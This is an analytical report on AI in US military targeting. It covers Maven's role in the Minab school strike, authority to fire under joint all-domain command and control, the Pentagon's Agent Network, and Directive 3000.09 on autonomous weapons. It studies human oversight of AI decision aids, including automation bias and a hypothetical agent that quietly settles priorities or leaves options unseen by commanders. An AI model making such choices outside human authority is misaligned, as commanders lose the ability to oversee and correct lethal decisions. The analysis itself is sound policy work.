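Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Iran gives a higher number of dead children, 168. In March the Pentagon opened an investigation under a general from outside Central Command, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. It has not released the report. The fullest account of the findings comes from officials who took part and spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, whose article appeared as the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Together with reports on the preliminary inquiry, it gives this sequence:

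1. The site was once part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017 new walls and entrances separated the school from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.
2. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies data on foreign militaries, missed the change and kept the site listed as military.
3. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them, but in a system that had no connection to the main database for targeting.
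4. Officers at Central Command created the coordinates for the strike from the outdated data, according to a New York Times report that Middle East Eye relays.
5. Staff entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it emerged as one of the targets recommended for the first day.
6. The site passed the remaining reviews, and American forces launched the missiles.

Teams that specialise in preventing civilian harm did not review the target. These teams map who lives and works around a target and look for less dangerous ways to strike it. Their review was not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams by about 90%, reducing Central Command's from ten people to one, and commanders also chose not to involve them in the planning. It is unclear whether they would have caught the mistake.

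Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and investigators could not explain why they did. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said users often form their own idea of what such a tool does.

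Staff who expected a warning were in effect treating the lack of one as evidence that a record was current, which is a form of automation bias. If 1% of records are out of date and an alarm catches 90% of those, a record that triggers no alarm has about a 0.1% chance of being out of date. If the software has no such alarm, the chance remains 1%. An officer who doesn't know whether the software has the alarm may believe that a record is ten times less likely to be out of date than it is.

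### What the human decision included

Eleven days after the strike, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. Hegseth later told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to a CNN report on ABC 17 News.

Both men's statements are about who held authority, and nothing known about Minab contradicts them. The officers who held that authority evidently let the strike go ahead, but this did not ensure that anyone looked at a recent picture of the building. The published accounts do not identify who gave the final approval or what that person saw.

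According to the Los Angeles Times, a UN fact-finding mission concluded in September 2026 that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and that this was worse than negligence. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike, and another the same day in the town of Lamerd, were war crimes. Its report is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike on the school.

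### Speed or old data

Defense One blames speed, arguing that Maven moved targets towards approval faster than people could validate them. Officials from the Pentagon inquiry support part of this. They said the order for an overwhelming first attack left less time to finalise targets, and that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

Other officials blamed old data. In March they told the New York Times that the mistake was "human error in wartime" and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. The record had already been wrong for years when the campaign began, so a staff without AI would have started from the same false entry. In *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026), Craig Jones, a lecturer on war at Newcastle University, said that human error exists with or without AI and cited the flawed intelligence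 behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The two explanations are compatible, because old data explains why the record was wrong and speed may explain why nobody corrected it before the strike. Speed cannot be the whole explanation, since the record stayed wrong for about nine years, most of them without any rush. But few people had a reason to re-examine the site until it became a likely target. The order shortened the final weeks, which offered the best chance to find the mistake.

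The inquiry also attributes a larger role to AI than officials did in March, listing overreliance on Maven among the causes. Its findings deserve more weight than the officials' account because investigators had months to establish what happened, although the public has only an anonymous summary. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because overreliance is itself a human error.

When software speeds up target preparation, a staff can use the time saved to check each target for longer or to produce more targets. Suppose a staff has 1,000 working hours, and each target takes three hours to prepare and one to check. It can finish 250 targets. If software cuts the preparation to almost nothing, the staff can check those 250 targets for four hours each, or check 1,000 targets for one hour each. In the second case, each target gets the same check as before, but if the error rate stays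 the same, there will be four times as many mistakes. The US Air Force's DASH trials suggested that faster drafting could give people more time to check. In Iran, the demand for targets seems to have taken up at least part of that time.

Jones says that AI increases errors "by orders of magnitude", but he gives no measurements to support this. At the same error rate, striking 1,000 targets a day instead of 300 would roughly triple the number of mistakes, so higher volume alone would have a smaller effect than he claims.

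Nor did an incoming missile set the deadline. Pentagon officials wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, which is a good reason to hit launchers and radars at once. It is a weaker reason to hurry over a building that has stood in the same place for years. The loss formula can show what a delay would have to cost to be unjustified. Suppose 1% of such records conceal a civilian site, a fresh check finds 80% of those, and waiting a day for the check loses 5% of a real target's military value. With Cm as the cost of failing to strike a real target and Cf as the cost of a wrongful strike:

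- The check prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.80 × Cf.
- The delay costs 0.99 × 0.05 × Cm.

The check is worthwhile if a wrongful strike is more than about six times as bad as losing the target. Most commanders would put a strike on a full school above that ratio, so under these assumptions they should by default leave unchecked buildings off the first day's list.

### What such tools do well and badly

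CSET considers this kind of software suitable for almost any decision, including targeting, that draws on large amounts of varied data, particularly if a staff repeats the decision in a regular cycle. CSET examines two other examples, resupplying ammunition to Army artillery units and planning daily air missions. In both, it expects software to let fewer people do the work faster and more flexibly while preserving quality and human judgement. These are projections from case studies, and a trial would still have to show that quality is preserved.

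In CSET's two cases, the main obstacle is getting data to the software, not writing the software. Individual units keep much of that data in presentation slides and in spreadsheets they designed themselves. The same problem had far worse consequences at Minab, where an analyst had recorded the right information in 2019 but it did not reach the database behind the target list. A display that combines 150 inputs can look complete to an officer who has no way of knowing what is missing.

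Software could also have helped find the mistake. Maven was originally meant to recognise objects in images, and comparing an old satellite image with a new one is a related task. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies, but there are no published figures for how many errors it misses or how often it raises false alarms.

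Even a fairly sensitive alarm would add little work. If it flagged 2% of 13,000 targets and an analyst needed half an hour to check each one, the checks would take 130 hours over 38 days. A much simpler rule would be that a person must examine a recent image of every site before it goes on a strike list. This rule wouldn't require AI, but it would require either enough analysts to examine the images or a shorter list.

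CSET recommends using new tools in command centres during real operations, so that users gain experience and engineers get feedback. It also wants teams at the commands to support evaluation. Kane and Chaudhry doubt that the Pentagon has the capacity to evaluate what it deploys. A strategy from January 2026 requires the Pentagon to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. In May the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in staff or facilities to test their models.

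Learning on the job is reasonable for ammunition deliveries, since a unit can often correct a wrong delivery with another one, but a wrongful strike is irreversible. Central Command could get much of the same feedback without real strikes by testing the software and staff on a practice target list that includes old records of buildings that have since changed use, then counting how many they catch.

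### What remains unpublished

The Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment to Pigman on how Maven had performed in the war. Three kinds of figures would say most about whether human approval worked:

- *Review times.* Someone would have to count the minutes each reviewer spent on a target, including work done before the war. The interval between strikes is no substitute.
- *Rejection rates.* The useful figures are how many recommendations people refused and how many of the wrong ones they caught.
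- *Error rates against earlier campaigns.* Without these, nobody can establish whether staffs with Maven misidentify buildings more or less often than staffs did without it.

The White House says that all 13,000 targets were legitimate, while the New York Times and other outlets have reported the destruction of civilian facilities. The strike on the school is not enough to estimate an error rate, because nobody has published a check of the other targets. If independent investigators examined 300 strikes chosen at random and found no misidentified targets, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 1%. That would still allow up to about 130 such mistakes among 13,000 targets.

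Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, set out what legislators should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. Legislators have had little information so far. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review of the Minab school strike (cited in The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In October, advisers to Hegseth were planning to hold back the report on the strike until after the November elections at the earliest, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*).

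A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days would not begin while the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing, as it still does.

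## Who decides in joint all-domain command and control

Years before the strike on Minab, an analyst recorded that the building had changed, but the system holding that record was not linked to the main targeting database. CJADC2, the Pentagon's concept for connecting data across all its services and commands, is meant to remove such barriers. It also lets more command posts and programs act on the same object, without settling which of them decides.

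### From separate chains to a shared network

Suppose an Army radar on a hill detects a cruise missile flying towards a destroyer, whose own radar cannot see the missile yet because it is below the horizon. In a force that commands each domain separately, the warning might travel like this:

1. The radar crew reports the track to its Army air defence post.
2. The post passes it to a joint operations centre, where an analyst reads it on one screen and types it into another system.
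3. The centre warns the ship over a Navy network.
4. The ship's crew looks for the missile with its own radar, and the captain decides whether to fire.

Retyping data this way is known as "swivel chair" analysis, a term used in *Defense Command and Control* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Under CJADC2, the radar's data would go straight into a network that the ship, nearby fighters and an Army missile battery could all read. Software would combine the data with reports from other sensors and could suggest which weapon to use. The ship could then start to respond before the missile came over the horizon.

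When one service owns the sensor, the command post and the weapon, it is usually obvious who decides. On a shared network these may belong to different services, so the answer is less clear. In this example, the Army found the missile, the Navy is its target, and an Air Force fighter may have the best shot. The domain in which something happens doesn't determine who is in charge either. Domains "do not mandate or imply command relationships", according to *Counterair Operations* (2019), the U.S. Air Force's doctrine for fighting enemy aircraft and missiles.

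The Pentagon set out its goals for joint all-domain command and control (JADC2) in 2019 and formed a team to coordinate the work in January 2020. In 2023 it added "combined" to the name, making it CJADC2, to reflect the importance of sharing data with allies. The original aim was to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely view this as unrealistic and unhelpful. The Pentagon asked for more than $1.4 billion for related work in fiscal year 2025, but CJADC2 has no single program or budget line that would mark its completion.

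In October 2024 the coordinating team issued a more precise description, listing 12 functions that CJADC2 systems should perform. They include tracking targets across domains, generating courses of action and sharing data with allies. The seventh is to distribute control and "manage authorities such as rules of engagement", the orders that define when units may use force. The Pentagon therefore expects the network to handle authority as well as data, but a commander must make a rule about who may fire before software can pass it on.

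### Who may fire in joint air defence

Air defence is where the US military has worked out these rules in most detail. The commander of a joint force, which combines units from several services, normally appoints an area air defense commander to plan and run the defence against aircraft and missiles. This officer can divide a large theatre into regions and sectors, each with a commander of its own. Two other kinds of authority come into play before anyone uses engagement authority:

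- *Identification authority* is the right to label the track, for example as friendly or hostile.
- *Commit authority* is the right to prepare for an engagement, for example by sending a fighter towards the track or telling a battery to follow it.

Commit authority does not include engagement authority, so an officer may send up a fighter and still need another officer's permission to fire. Engagement authority starts with the joint force commander, who normally delegates it to the area air defense commander. That officer can delegate it further to a region or sector but must specify the conditions and limits.

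A weapons control status then sets how sure a crew must be before it fires:

| Status | What a crew may fire at |
|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything it has not identified as friendly |
| Weapons tight | Only what it has identified as hostile |
| Weapons hold | Only what threatens the crew itself, or what a superior orders it to engage |

The three statuses differ mainly in how they treat unidentified tracks. Under "free", crews miss fewer threats but fire at more friendly aircraft than under "tight". Whoever sets the status therefore chooses between these two errors in the loss formula for every crew, before any of them sees a track.

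Missile batteries also work under one of three modes of control. In centralized control, a higher command post assigns each target. In decentralized control, batteries choose their own targets while the higher post watches and steps in to prevent a duplicate shot or an attack on a friendly aircraft. In autonomous control, a battery that has lost contact with its superiors decides for itself within its standing orders. The first two modes resemble approval and veto, except that the higher post supervises a crew rather than a machine.

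Self-defence is an exception to this arrangement. The U.S. Air Force describes it as a right inherent in all weapons control procedures, though the instructions for the operation determine whether it extends to defending others. If a missile flies towards two ships sailing close together, both captains may have the right to fire, whatever the sector commander has planned. The captain of a third ship with a better shot may lack that right because the missile does not threaten that ship.

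The roles also depend on the kind of threat. The U.S. Air Force assigns attacks on enemy airfields and missile launchers to the commander of the air component, and defence against aircraft and missiles in flight to the area air defense commander. One officer often does both jobs. The ground commander is responsible for stopping rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, which the 2023 edition calls "countering indirect fire", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*. A small attack drone does not fit neatly into this division. It is an aircraft, which suggests the area air defense commander should handle it, but the guns of the base it is attacking may be the only weapons that can reach it in time.

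An earlier version of the joint doctrine took seven years to write, and the services spent the last two or three of them arguing over phrases and sometimes single words, according to *Airpower Gains in the Doctrine Wars* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. They disagreed about how they would fight together, not about who would buy which equipment. They eventually agreed on a text, so joint air defence today has written roles, but a new type of weapon can appear faster than the services can rewrite those roles.

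### Three command posts and one track

A decision node is a command post, crew or software agent in a network that can make or block a decision. A small force might have six sensors, three command posts and five weapons. If any sensor can inform any post and any post can direct any weapon, there are 6 × 3 × 5 = 90 paths from detecting a target to firing at it. If the same force is divided by domain, with two sensors and two weapons each for the land and sea posts and two sensors and one weapon for the air post, there are 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 paths.

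The network exists to provide the extra 80 paths, so that if an enemy destroys one radar or launcher, many others remain usable. Not all of these paths add to the confusion about authority, which comes from leaving all three command posts free to act. Thirty of the 90 paths run through each post, so if one post has authority over a given track, it alone decides and the force can still choose among six sensors and five weapons.

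Suppose all three see a hostile missile, each can order one shot, and none knows what the others will do. If each has an 80% chance of firing, there is about a 90% chance that two or more will fire. If each assumes the missile is somebody else's responsibility and has only a 20% chance of firing, there is about a 51% chance that nobody will fire.

| Arrangement | Nobody fires | Exactly one fires | Two or more fire |
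|---|---|---|---|
| Three posts, each fires with probability 0.8 | 0.8% | 9.6% | 89.6% |
| Three posts, each fires with probability 0.2 | 51.2% | 38.4% | 10.4% |
| Three posts, each fires with probability 1/3 | 29.6% | 44.4% | 25.9% |
| One decider and one successor | 1% | 99% | 0% |

If the aim is a single shot, three independent posts can do no better than the third row, so making them bolder or more cautious doesn't solve the problem. The last row assumes that the decider acts in time in 90% of cases, and that the successor acts in 90% of the remaining cases and never when the decider has acted in time. In practice, a successor will sometimes misjudge whether the decider has acted, which produces a few duplicate shots.

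A commander may well want to fire two interceptors at one missile. If each hits 70% of the time, two raise the chance of a hit to 91%. But three posts that each fire with a probability of 0.8 use an average of 2.4 interceptors per missile, whether or not anyone wants that many. A stock of 60 would then last for 25 missiles, instead of 60 at one interceptor each. If the track is really a returning jet, the extra shots only make the aircrew more likely to die.

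Better data alone does not fix this and can make it worse. The calculation treats the three posts as independent, but if they all see the same track and follow the same rules, they will tend to either all fire or all hold fire. A shared picture helps only if it also shows what the other posts are doing. A message that one post has fired prevents a duplicate shot only if it arrives before a second post fires, and ten seconds may not be enough time for that.

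Sharing one label for each track can make it less likely that any command post is wrong, but more likely that all of them are. Suppose three posts each misidentify 10% of friendly tracks. If they identify tracks separately and their errors are independent, at least one post is wrong about 27% of the time, but all three are wrong only 0.1% of the time. If they share one label, all three are wrong 10% of the time, and nobody is likely to object. Some systems, including Aegis and Patriot, can label tracks automatically, so one machine's mistake could reach every post in the network before a person has looked at the track.

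### What the audits show about responsibility

GAO examined CJADC2 between December 2022 and April 2025 and interviewed officials from the services and all 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or a specialised field. Its main findings were:

- The Pentagon had no framework to guide spending on CJADC2 or measure progress towards it.
- The services and commands were pursuing their own projects largely in isolation. GAO gives examples of separate data systems at eight combatant commands, and officials at several commands could not explain how their efforts contributed to CJADC2.
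- Some of the largest obstacles lay outside the purview of the officials leading the effort, and nobody interviewed knew of anyone working on several of them.

Classification rules are the clearest example of the third finding. A service's authority to classify its data does not allow it to move that data between networks with different classification levels. Several officials could not readily share classified information with allies. The coordinating team cannot change the rules either, so GAO concluded that the problem needs the attention of more senior leaders.

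GAO recommended that the Pentagon create a framework, share the lessons of its experiments and address the main obstacles. The Pentagon agreed with the last two recommendations but only partly with the first, saying that an existing process for managing its investments could serve the framework's purpose once it was fully in place. In July 2026, GAO still listed all three as open, meaning its auditors had not confirmed that the Pentagon had met them, though the Pentagon may have taken some action.

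The work has produced some results without a framework. At the time of the audit, the Pentagon had held 12 of its Global Information Dominance Experiments, which take place about every three months and use live data. Central Command told GAO that methods demonstrated in one experiment let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. That figure measures volume and does not show how many of the targets were correct, or whether two commands ever acted on the same one.

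A second study, *Pathways to Implementing Comprehensive and Collaborative JADC2* (2022), compares five ways to run the effort: each service develops its own systems, or a joint office, an independent agency, a lead service or a lead combatant command takes charge. It draws on almost 20 confidential discussions that researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held with military, civilian and industry experts. One interviewee liked the joint office because it would offer a "forehead Congress can thump" if the systems failed to work together. CSIS favours leaving much of the buying to the services and making a joint body responsible for compatibility. Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing, supported the study, which is a reason for caution about its advice on buying commercial technology but has little bearing on its account of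 who is responsible for what.

Nearly all of this is about responsibility for building the network. Authority to fight with it is a separate matter, and the two studies contain much less about it:

| Question | Kind of responsibility | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Who guides spending across the services? | Building | GAO found no framework for it |
| Who can remove barriers caused by secrecy rules? | Building, with effects in battle | The leaders of CJADC2 cannot |
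| Who decides what an ally may see during a battle? | Fighting | CSIS's interviewees considered it unsettled |
| Who may fire at a given track? | Fighting | Doctrine assigns it, and neither study tested how well that works |

GAO examined how the Pentagon defines CJADC2, tracks it and removes obstacles to sharing data, so its findings offer little evidence about whether American forces know who may fire. CSIS's discussion of allies is the closest either study comes to the conduct of a battle. Interviewees asked who would notice during a fight that an ally needed more data, and who would be in charge of sending it. They worried more about this than about the technology.

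The two kinds of responsibility are still connected, because failures in building can leave an officer with authority but no means of using it. An officer with engagement authority over a sector cannot use it against a track that secrecy rules keep off the screen. In an example from GAO, the United States may have data-sharing agreements with both Australia and Japan but cannot put them in the same data-sharing environment if they have no agreement with each other. A force from the three countries might then have to work from two pictures, with a missile visible in only one. Allied governments also keep their own rules on when their forces may fire, so an American commander may see that an allied battery has the best shot but be unable to order it to fire. After the friendly-fire losses over Kuwait, it was not even clear who had held engagement authority.

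### Agents that rank options for several commands

An AI agent is software that carries out multi-step tasks for a user, such as searching databases and writing up the result. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced an "Agent Network" to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", as quoted in Washington Technology's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026). A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

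The Agent Network launched in June with the combatant commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". They do not select or strike targets by themselves, and commanders remain in charge of every decision. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* describes the human role more loosely as supervisory, which would put the commander on the loop rather than in it. The official statement is the better source for the policy, but which description fits in practice will depend on how many options commanders receive and how long they have to consider each one.

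Even an agent that can only recommend is a decision node, because it can block a decision by leaving an option off the list. It can also settle a priority that no commander has set. Suppose the Pacific and European commands both want the same bomber. Each commander has rated the value of the target on a scale of ten, and an agent multiplies the rating by the chance of success:

| | Value given by the commander | Chance of success | Score |
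|---|---|---|---|
| Target in the Pacific | 8 | 50% | 4.0 |
| Target in Europe | 6 | 80% | 4.8 |

The agent ranks the European target first. But the two commanders rated their own targets without comparing them, and the calculation gives a point in either region the same weight. If the defence secretary considered the Pacific one and a half times as important, the Pacific target would score 6.0 and come first. Weighting the regions equally is also a choice, and if a programmer left the weights equal, nobody with command authority made it.

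Keeping a human in the loop may not reveal that two commands want the same weapon. If the software offers a bomber only to the European commander, he sees a good option and approves it, while the Pacific commander sees a list without the bomber. Both have decided everything they were shown. Only the president and the defence secretary have authority over both commands, and neither would learn of the conflict. The Pentagon has not announced that the Agent Network divides weapons between commands, so this is a risk to check for rather than a known fault. Whenever two commands want the same weapon, the software should show the conflict to both and refer it to a named official.

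A shared agent can also make one report look like several. If the agents of three commands each flag the same ship from one satellite image, officers may count the alerts as three separate confirmations. Listing the original source next to each alert would prevent most of these mistakes.

Agents may not be able to rank options reliably. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argues that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, a unit of text roughly the size of a word, and will invent answers to any task that needs more. Dividing scarce weapons among many targets takes a lot of computation, so the objection is relevant. But an agent can pass the calculation to an ordinary program, which doesn't have this limit. The agent may still give that program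 the wrong numbers, so Sikka's argument is a better reason to check the inputs than to abandon agents.

Governing the agents may prove harder than building them. A defence official who works on intelligence security, but not on the Agent Network, told Defense One that many offices are deploying agents and that people can build their own. The official said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge, and Defense One reports that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. One official's opinion is weak evidence, but it is consistent with GAO's finding that commands build their own systems when nobody coordinates them. The Agent Network is partly a response to this problem, since MeriTalk reports that it aims to offer agents over a common network so that units don't have to build separate tools.

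### A new command for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon is also planning a headquarters whose position in the chain of command has not been settled. On 30 September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star officer. According to an internal memo of 30 November, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to have an initial capability by 1 October 2027.

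The command's approved mission is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" unmanned systems and to "deliver persistent combat power". Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", which would let it do some of what the Army and Navy do to equip their forces. Creating a new combatant command requires legislation. If Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

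The memo, as Vincent describes it, does not settle who would hold engagement authority over the command's drones. US Special Operations Command offers one model. It buys some of its own equipment and trains its forces, which then usually fight under a regional commander. If the new command works the same way, its drones will fit into existing chains of command. If it directs drones itself in several regions, a regional commander and the drone commander could both have a claim to decide on the same target. The planners can still settle this in the founding documents, which would be much easier than settling it during a battle.

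### Assigning authority, and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to name one decider for each type of target in each area. For example, the sector commander could decide on cruise missiles, and a base commander on small drones within five kilometres of the base. This removes most duplicate shots and most gaps, but a crew that mistakes a drone for a cruise missile will refer it to the wrong officer, and one decider can have too many targets to handle in time. If 12 missiles arrive within a minute and the officer needs ten seconds for each, six get no decision. The commander then needs a second decider with a separate share of the tracks, or has to delegate part of the work to machines in advance.

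A commander with clear authority and a complete picture may also make too many of the decisions. The U.S. Air Force warns that modern communications let senior commanders direct missions from afar, and that this may not work in a demanding fight. It says some commanders came close to doing this in recent operations. Its principle is to control air operations centrally but leave execution to the lowest level that can manage it.

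Authority also has to pass down when links fail, as it already does for missile batteries under autonomous control. The drawback is that an isolated crew gains authority just when it has the least information. As with a strike drone that loses contact, it is safer to narrow what the crew may do, for example to firing only at objects heading straight for it. A link that fails in only one direction creates a subtler problem. The sector commander may believe the crew is still following orders while the crew believes it is on its own, and both then make decisions for the battery.

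One solution is to give authority an expiry time. A battery might hold authority over a group of tracks until 09:30 unless the sector post renews it, and its successor might take over at 09:31. Neither needs to contact the other at handover, but nobody may fire during the minute between except in self-defence. Accurate clocks could cut the gap to a second or less, though even that matters when only ten seconds are available.

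These arrangements work only if people know who currently has authority. Networks that share tracks already attach a number and an identity to each track. They could also attach who holds engagement authority, who is next in line, and when that authority expires. This would take very little data, and it is a natural use of the function for managing authorities in the Pentagon's 2024 list. It would also help investigators establish who was responsible. But people may trust the record when it is wrong. If the network goes down, the record may still list an officer whose post no longer exists, and an enemy who breaks into the network could change the record to show that nobody has authority. Crews therefore need a default they can apply without the network.

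Written roles can also fail in ways that nobody notices until people use them under pressure. To find these failures, a force should run exercises in which it cuts a link or removes a command post in the middle of an engagement, then count how often two posts fire and how often none does. The published results of the DASH trials cover how well crews plan with software, but not what happens when several posts claim one target. The exercises would take time on ships, aircraft and training ranges. To be 95% confident that handovers work at least 95% of the time, a force would need 59 successful handovers in a row. It could run most of these in simulators, and a smaller number at sea to check that the simulators are realistic.

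### The case against fixed roles

Some reasons for building a network are also reasons to be wary of fixing in advance who decides. An enemy who learns which post decides on missiles knows which post to attack first. CSIS expects enemies to attack a network's nodes with cyber, electronic and conventional weapons, and concludes that information should have several routes. By the same argument, more than one post should be able to make a given decision. Roles written in peacetime will also miss cases that nobody foresaw, and mission command exists partly to handle them.

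Succession largely removes the risk of a single point of failure. Suppose an enemy has a 30% chance of knocking out any one post, independently of the others. If only one post can decide, the force has a 30% chance of being left without a decision. With three posts, the chance of losing all of them is 2.7%, whether all three may decide at any time or two are successors to the first. Succession also avoids most of the duplicate shots that come from letting all three decide. However, each successor has to notice the loss of the post before it, which takes time that three independent posts would not need.

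The worry about slow adaptation is harder to answer. A list of target types leaves out weapons developed after it was written, and the services once took seven years to agree on a text. Part of the answer is to name someone who decides on anything the list does not cover. Another part is to agree on a rule for choosing who decides, instead of naming a fixed person. For example, every post could apply the rule that the ship closest to the missile's path decides, so the decider would change as the ships move, without a new order or a meeting. This works as long as the posts share the same picture of where the ships and the missile are. Otherwise, two ships may each calculate that they are the closest, or neither may.

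How loosely to define roles depends on how much time there is to decide. When a force has hours to plan a strike, commanders can negotiate over who decides and correct a poor arrangement before anyone fires, so loose roles do little harm and may produce a better plan. American rules for strikes on targets that appear without warning already allow some flexibility. Near the front line, attackers must normally coordinate with the other commanders whose forces are affected. In exceptional circumstances, a joint force commander can allow an attack without this coordination, but the commander of the attacking force then accepts the greater risk of hitting friendly troops. With ten seconds left, there is no time to negotiate, and a ship can be lost because three officers who could each have saved it waited for one another to act.

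## What rules require when there is no time for human approval

Neither US policy nor the law of armed conflict requires a person to approve every shot, so a captain with ten seconds left to act may let a machine fire. The rules place most human duties earlier, on the people who design and test the weapon and on the commander who decides where, when and at what it may fire by itself.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

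The main US policy on weapons that choose their own targets is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not define "appropriate", but the phrase cannot mean approval of each shot. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it allows such weapons under certain conditions. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding whether to switch the weapon on and within what limits. More specific requirements support the central rule:

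- Testers must try the weapon against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures.
- The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator.
- The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs, which the system performs, and how to switch functions on and off.
- The services must certify that operators have had the training to exercise judgment over the weapon.

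Controls of that kind might have prevented the Patriot launch of April 2003 that Hawley considers unintended.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what the operator has selected. If an officer tells a battery to engage six missiles already on the screen, the battery is semi-autonomous, because a person chose that specific group. If the officer tells it to engage any missile of that type that appears in the next hour, it is autonomous, because a type of target does not count as a specific group. Pre-delegation to a machine nearly always covers a type of target, so the weapon usually counts as autonomous.

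Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The directive exempts supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that leave too little time or involve too many weapons at once. The weapon does not have to be located at the base it protects. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles. Both exemptions remove only the need for senior approval, so the rules on testing, legal review and human judgment still apply.

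They also cover only "materiel" targets. The directive leaves the definition of that term to a separate Pentagon dictionary and does not explain how it applies to crewed aircraft, which Patriot, a defence meant for missiles, has hit by mistake. Supervision is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the operator must be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, but the directive sets no minimum time for doing so. If a ship's gun has two seconds to fire, the sailor watching it may be able to cut a burst short but not prevent it.

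It is unclear how often the senior review has restrained anyone. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review, or those that did had received a waiver, which the deputy defence secretary can grant for urgent military need.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping its ambiguous 2012 wording on human judgment. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that this wording has been central to the American position at the United Nations, so changing it would have been significant. Flexible wording is practical because no single level of human involvement suits both a two-second gun engagement and a strike planned over three days. But the flexibility also makes it hard to show that any weapon breaks the rule.

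The directive also has gaps in coverage. It does not bind the CIA, as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out, and it excludes cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. It may therefore not cover software that only proposes targets, like the software used before the Minab strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system.

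### Whether the 2023 text is still in force

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new edition by early December. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, from October, and Vincent's article of 2 December both describe the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons, but neither mentions a new edition.

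That is weak evidence, because the Pentagon sometimes changes its rules without announcing it. In April it approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, which the public learned about only when Bloomberg obtained it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries the Bloomberg report, a new chapter describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war may require fully autonomous ones. The 2023 directive is therefore the latest version known to the public, and it is probably still in force.

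The doctrine's chapter is about the future and does not itself authorise any weapon. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". Taken literally, this does not describe automatic air defences, which fire unless someone stops them. The official may not have counted their firing as a critical operational decision, or may have been using "in the loop" loosely.

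The White House's definitions give some idea of what an update could contain. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a person on the loop can do without approving anything. It defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals", which seems to exclude machines. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the order could signal a major change in policy.

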